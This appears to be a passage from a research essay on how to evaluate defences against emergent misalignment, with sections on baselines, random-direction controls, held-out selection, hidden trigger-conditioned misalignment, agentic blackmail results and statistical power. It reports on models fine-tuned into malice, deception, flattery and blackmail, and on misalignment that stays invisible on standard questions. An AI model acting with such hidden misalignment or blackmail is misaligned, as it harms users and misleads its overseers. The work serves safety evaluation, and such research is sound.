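The checkpoint result depends on oracle selection, since Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe checkpoints by running their misalignment benchmark on each one. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36, and for one model it moved from step 24 to step 12 when the seed changed. A step limit chosen in advance would therefore have had to be very early to be safe. A fairer rule would use only task performance, such as keeping the first checkpoint that has learned 90% of what the full run learns. Their figures imply that this rule would have worked in five of the seven runs. In the other two, misalignment appeared when the model had learned only 75% or 87% of the task.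 "Safe" here means no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

The baseline must also fail reliably for a comparison to show that the method prevents the failure. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds, and three others with just one. A researcher who compared one plain run with one guided run could credit the method with preventing misalignment that a different seed would also have prevented.

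Every comparison should include a KL penalty and interleaving, since Kaczér and colleagues found both nearly as effective as preventive steering. It should also include a prompt-based method such as inoculation prompting, which did much better in their larger model than in their smaller one. Each baseline should be implemented well. For interleaving, this means trying answers that the original model wrote, and taking care over their quality. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. A careless set of ordinary examples would be a weak baseline, like the small networks that made some domain generalization methods look good.

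A method that uses activations to decide which examples to drop needs a different baseline, in which a language model reads the examples and removes the same number. When the fault is easy to see in the text, as with bold type or web links, a text search may be enough.

Training on the same prompts with good answers is also a useful baseline, because it separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning in general. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the secure version of the code dataset raised the share of incoherent general answers from 1.1% to 10.7%. That increase occurred without harmful training answers, so it should not count for or against a defence against malice.

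### Directions with the wrong meaning

Preventive steering can have large effects that are mostly unrelated to the trait it targets. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teach them to hallucinate, or invent facts, while adding a hallucination direction at different strengths. At the highest strength, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 77.3% for hallucination, but it complied with only 4.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, compared with 72.3% after the same training without steering. Most of this drop occurred at strengths that hardly changed the hallucination score.

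The hallucination direction may overlap with whatever the model uses to refuse requests. Or adding any large vector during training may protect the model's existing safety training, which the hallucination data seem to erode. Tang and colleagues did not train with a random vector, so their results fit both explanations. They also ran each condition only once, although the effect appeared in all three models.

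Adding a random direction of the same length at the same layer would help to separate them. In the experiments on visual question answering, random guidance reproduced nearly all of the gain that researchers had attributed to human explanations. But a random direction may affect the model too little to be a fair comparison, because it barely overlaps with the direction of any particular concept the model uses. In $d$ dimensions, its cosine similarity with any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.017 for 3,600 dimensions, roughly the width of a seven-billion-weight model.

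A direction for an unrelated concept is a harder test. For example, the researcher could apply the same recipe to formal and informal answers and rescale the result to the length of the "evil" direction. If steering towards formality prevents malice almost as well, the benefit has little to do with the "evil" direction's meaning. The researcher could also shuffle the labels on the evil and helpful answers before subtracting the averages, which keeps the peculiarities of the text but removes the meaning. Shuffled gaze maps served a similar purpose for image models.

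One control run with a random direction is not enough, because random directions differ in their effects. If the real direction's meaning made no difference, it would beat 19 random directions only one time in 20. Those 19 extra training runs are practical for a small model but much less so for a large one. Other kinds of guided method need equivalent controls. A filter should be compared with dropping the same number of examples at random, and a penalty on SAE features with a penalty on random features that are active about as often.

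### Choosing settings without the test

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a selection rule. An interpretability-guided method is also incomplete without a rule for choosing the direction, layer and strength before the final test.

Leaving out one known fault at a time is a natural choice. Suppose a developer knows of five faults that earlier fine-tuning runs have caused, including malice, flattery and invented web links. She uses four of them to choose the layer, the strength and the recipe for building directions, applies those choices unchanged to the fifth, and repeats this until each fault has been left out once. With preventive steering, she has to know the name of the fifth fault because the recipe needs a description of it, but she never uses its test questions. For a method that is supposed to discover unwanted features by itself,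 the name has to stay hidden too.

Results from image models justify only modest expectations. In DomainBed, holding out a domain led to slightly worse settings than ordinary validation did, and later refinements of the rule brought no reliable gain. The procedure may also pick a poor strength because five faults are few and may have little in common. It would still give a more realistic estimate of how the method handles a fault that nobody tuned it for, and a researcher with a better rule could commit to that one in advance instead.

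Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took a similar precaution. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of misalignment, and he kept the two with the clearest shifts. Because he had chosen them for their large effects, he wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, harmful medical training lowered the rate of acceptable answers about the model's own interests by 12 points, compared with about 18 in the preliminary run. Chance could explain the difference, since the earlier estimate had an interval of 7 to 30 points, but one would also expect a smaller effect on new questions after selecting the largest effects.

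The eight questions used in most studies of emergent misalignment have this problem too. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues selected them after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on these questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers had preregistered. A study that relies on these eight questions will tend to overstate both the misalignment and the benefit of fixing it.

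Oracle results belong in a separate table, with the baselines given the same access to the target questions. Researchers should also count every time they score a version of the method on those questions, including versions they discard. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an alternative to capping that number, a technique from differential privacy that adds random noise to each score before the researcher sees it, so that repeated scoring reveals less about the particular test examples.

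Comparing many methods can also produce false positives. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about one pair would appear to differ by chance even if all seven were equal. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply Holm's correction to every pair, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. With 21 pairs, the smallest p-value must then be below 0.0024 to count as significant.

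### Changes of wording, subject and failure

A defence can pass the usual tests because the questions look nothing like the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% on the same questions when a system prompt required the model to answer with a Python string.

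The effect also occurs without computer code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and only these recipes contained fish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip. Inoculation prompting left similar triggers, including system prompts that meant the opposite of the one used in training.

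These results weaken the case for the simple defences, which may succeed on standard questions partly by hiding the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues studied mixing, later training on good data, and inoculation prompting, but not preventive steering. If steering also removed the misalignment under these cues, it would have an advantage over the simple defences, but standard questions would not reveal it. Every trial should therefore include questions reworded to resemble the training data.

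The questions should also cover new subjects and new kinds of failure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark, EMERGE, that does both. It has 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. The researchers sorted the items into 15 subjects and removed those that match the fine-tuning data, so a request for malware does not count against a model trained on insecure code. They measure each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

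$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

where $r_b$ and $r_b'$ are the rates of misbehaviour $b$ before and after fine-tuning. If a model's rate of deception rises from 60% to 76%, for example, then $\Delta_b$ is 0.4.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and compared this measure with the usual eight questions. Scores on the eight questions tracked the average change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but gave little information about which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, although their measure for discrimination had risen by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of these differences may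 be due to the seed.

Averaging over failures can also hide harm. When Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B with a direction for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, fell from 67% to 61% on another and was unchanged on HarmBench. Its score on a general knowledge test barely moved. A paper that reported only one of these tests could have concluded that the side effects were harmful, beneficial or negligible, depending on the test.

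### Agents, reasoning and reinforcement learning

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) notes that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely in single-turn chat. Many people now use language models as agents that call tools and act over many steps. A steering strength that works in chat may not work for an agent, so at least one final test should involve tools.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to those conversations, performance on the agentic tests improved faster, even though the tasks never required the tools. The success of the advice data shows that training in chat can carry over to agents, and also that two datasets can produce equal scores on the agentic test but different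 scores on the audit. The agentic test therefore has to stay out of the tuning.

Kaplan found an equally important difference within chat. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model's rate of acceptable answers to questions about its own interests differed from that of a model trained only on correct advice.

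| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model seemed unaffected until Kaplan turned off its reasoning. Directions read from its activations moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, which supports examining the model's internals, but he took those readings with reasoning off, when the change was visible from the answers alone. Trials should report results with reasoning on and off, because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

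Tests should also vary the form of training. In Kaczér and colleagues' trial, preventive steering left supervised learning of harmless tasks intact but severely impaired reinforcement learning. Developers who intend to use a method for both should test it in both. The method's effects should also survive any later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, gave improvements that persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. They do not claim that training on these documents would protect a model whose later training rewards cheating.

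In each of these conditions, the researcher should measure whether the model learned the intended skill, because a low rate of misalignment can mean that the model learned little rather than that it is robust. Domingues and colleagues found almost no change in Qwen3.8-27B on any of their 13 datasets. The training had converged, but they suspect that the added weights had a limited effect on the model's unusual architecture. The researcher should also measure the share of incoherent answers. Most studies exclude these answers before computing the misalignment rate, so a method that turns malicious answers into nonsense appears to succeed.

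### How many questions are enough

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning produces misaligned answers 5% of the time and a guided method 2% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\ \frac{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.98}{(0.05 - 0.02)^2} \approx 585$$

independent answers. Sampling 25 answers to each of 24 questions gives 600, which looks sufficient. But answers to the same question resemble each other, because some questions invite misaligned answers more than others do. If $N$ questions get $m$ answers each, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth only

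$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. As $m$ grows, this approaches $N/\rho$, which for 24 questions and a correlation of 0.2 is 120. The table shows how little repeated sampling helps.

| Answers per question | Effective answers from 24 questions | Questions needed for 585 effective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 585 |
| 10 | 86 | 164 |
| 100 | 115 | 122 |
| No limit | 120 | 117 |

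With 120 effective answers, the chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2% is only about 24%. In many studies the chance is even lower, because the 24 questions are eight questions, each asked in three formats. If changing the format adds no more variety than sampling again, there are at most 40 effective answers.

The calculation so far treats the two arms as if they had answered different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which removes much of the variation in how provocative the questions are. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' true rates of misaligned answers on a question, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of single answers around those rates, the number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$ is

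$$N = (1.96+0.84)^2\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_A) + \mathrm{Var}(x_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B) + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/m}{\delta^2}$$

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed through the covariance term. With 100 answers per question, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' rates lowers that number from 122 to 69, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 37. Even with unlimited sampling, 24 questions would be enough only if the correlation were about 0.87. The actual correlation may well be lower, because a method that fixes the model's behavior on some questions but not others weakens it.

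Kaplan used 30 questions in six wordings each, treated the questions, not the wordings, as independent, and paired the arms. When the model nearly always answered well, he could detect changes of about three points. When its answers varied more, he could detect only changes of 6.5 to 11 points, and he estimated that detecting a five-point change would take 50 to 140 questions. Repeated scoring showed that the judge caused at most 16% of the noise, so a better judge would have helped much less than adding questions.

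Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose the true misalignment rate varies between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With one run per arm, this variation alone gives the difference between arms a standard error of 1.4 points. Detecting a three-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 1.07 points, so one run per arm can't be enough, and two would barely be enough.

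Large effects take much less data to detect. A fall from 18.8% to 1%, roughly what Kaczér and colleagues reported for their best methods, can be detected with only about 40 independent answers. Distinguishing two defences with rates of 2.2% and 1.0%, like those for random and selected interleaving, would take about 1,700. Most trials can therefore show that a defence works, at least on the questions tested, with far fewer answers than they would need to rank it against a good alternative. When a trial finds no difference, its published results should include how large a difference it could have missed.

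### Is this too much to ask of early work?

Researchers with small budgets could object that these requirements would end work on a new idea before anyone knew whether it was any good. Testing seven methods with ten tuning trials each already takes 70 training runs, before any repeats, controls or reinforcement learning. The objection has some merit, because a strict comparison can also make a promising method look bad. AND-mask did worse than plain training on DomainBed but far better on an artificial dataset that matched its assumptions. Researchers who had seen only the DomainBed average might have dropped the idea.

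Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accepted that methods without a sound selection rule "may be useful as stepping-stones in a research agenda". An early paper can report an oracle result and label it as one. The claim is then only that some setting of the method works on one known failure, and the paper needs evidence only for that.

Several of the demands also take little compute or effort. Computing a steering vector took Kaczér and colleagues less than one GPU-hour per model, and drawing a random one takes almost no time, so the simplest control requires one more training run. Interleaving 5% extra data adds about 5% to the compute for a run. Asking 120 questions 20 times each produces as many answers as asking 24 questions 100 times each, but the larger set of questions is far more informative. Domingues and colleagues have published their questions and code, so a small team doesn't have to write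 its own.

A reasonable minimum for a first paper would be plain fine-tuning with a tuned learning rate, interleaving, a random direction, two or three seeds, and one set of questions that nobody looks at until the end. Tests with agents and reinforcement learning can wait until someone proposes the method for general use. Szablewski and colleagues found that a planted behaviour can be easier or harder to read depending on how it was trained in, which is a reason to add ordinary preference data at that stage too. A company that plans to apply a method to every customer's model can more easily pay for these tests and has less excuse for skipping them.

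If the standard were fixed, researchers would learn which reworded questions and agentic tasks it includes and tune their methods on them, so the held-out shifts would become ordinary validation data. Someone other than a method's developers would therefore have to keep writing new shifts.
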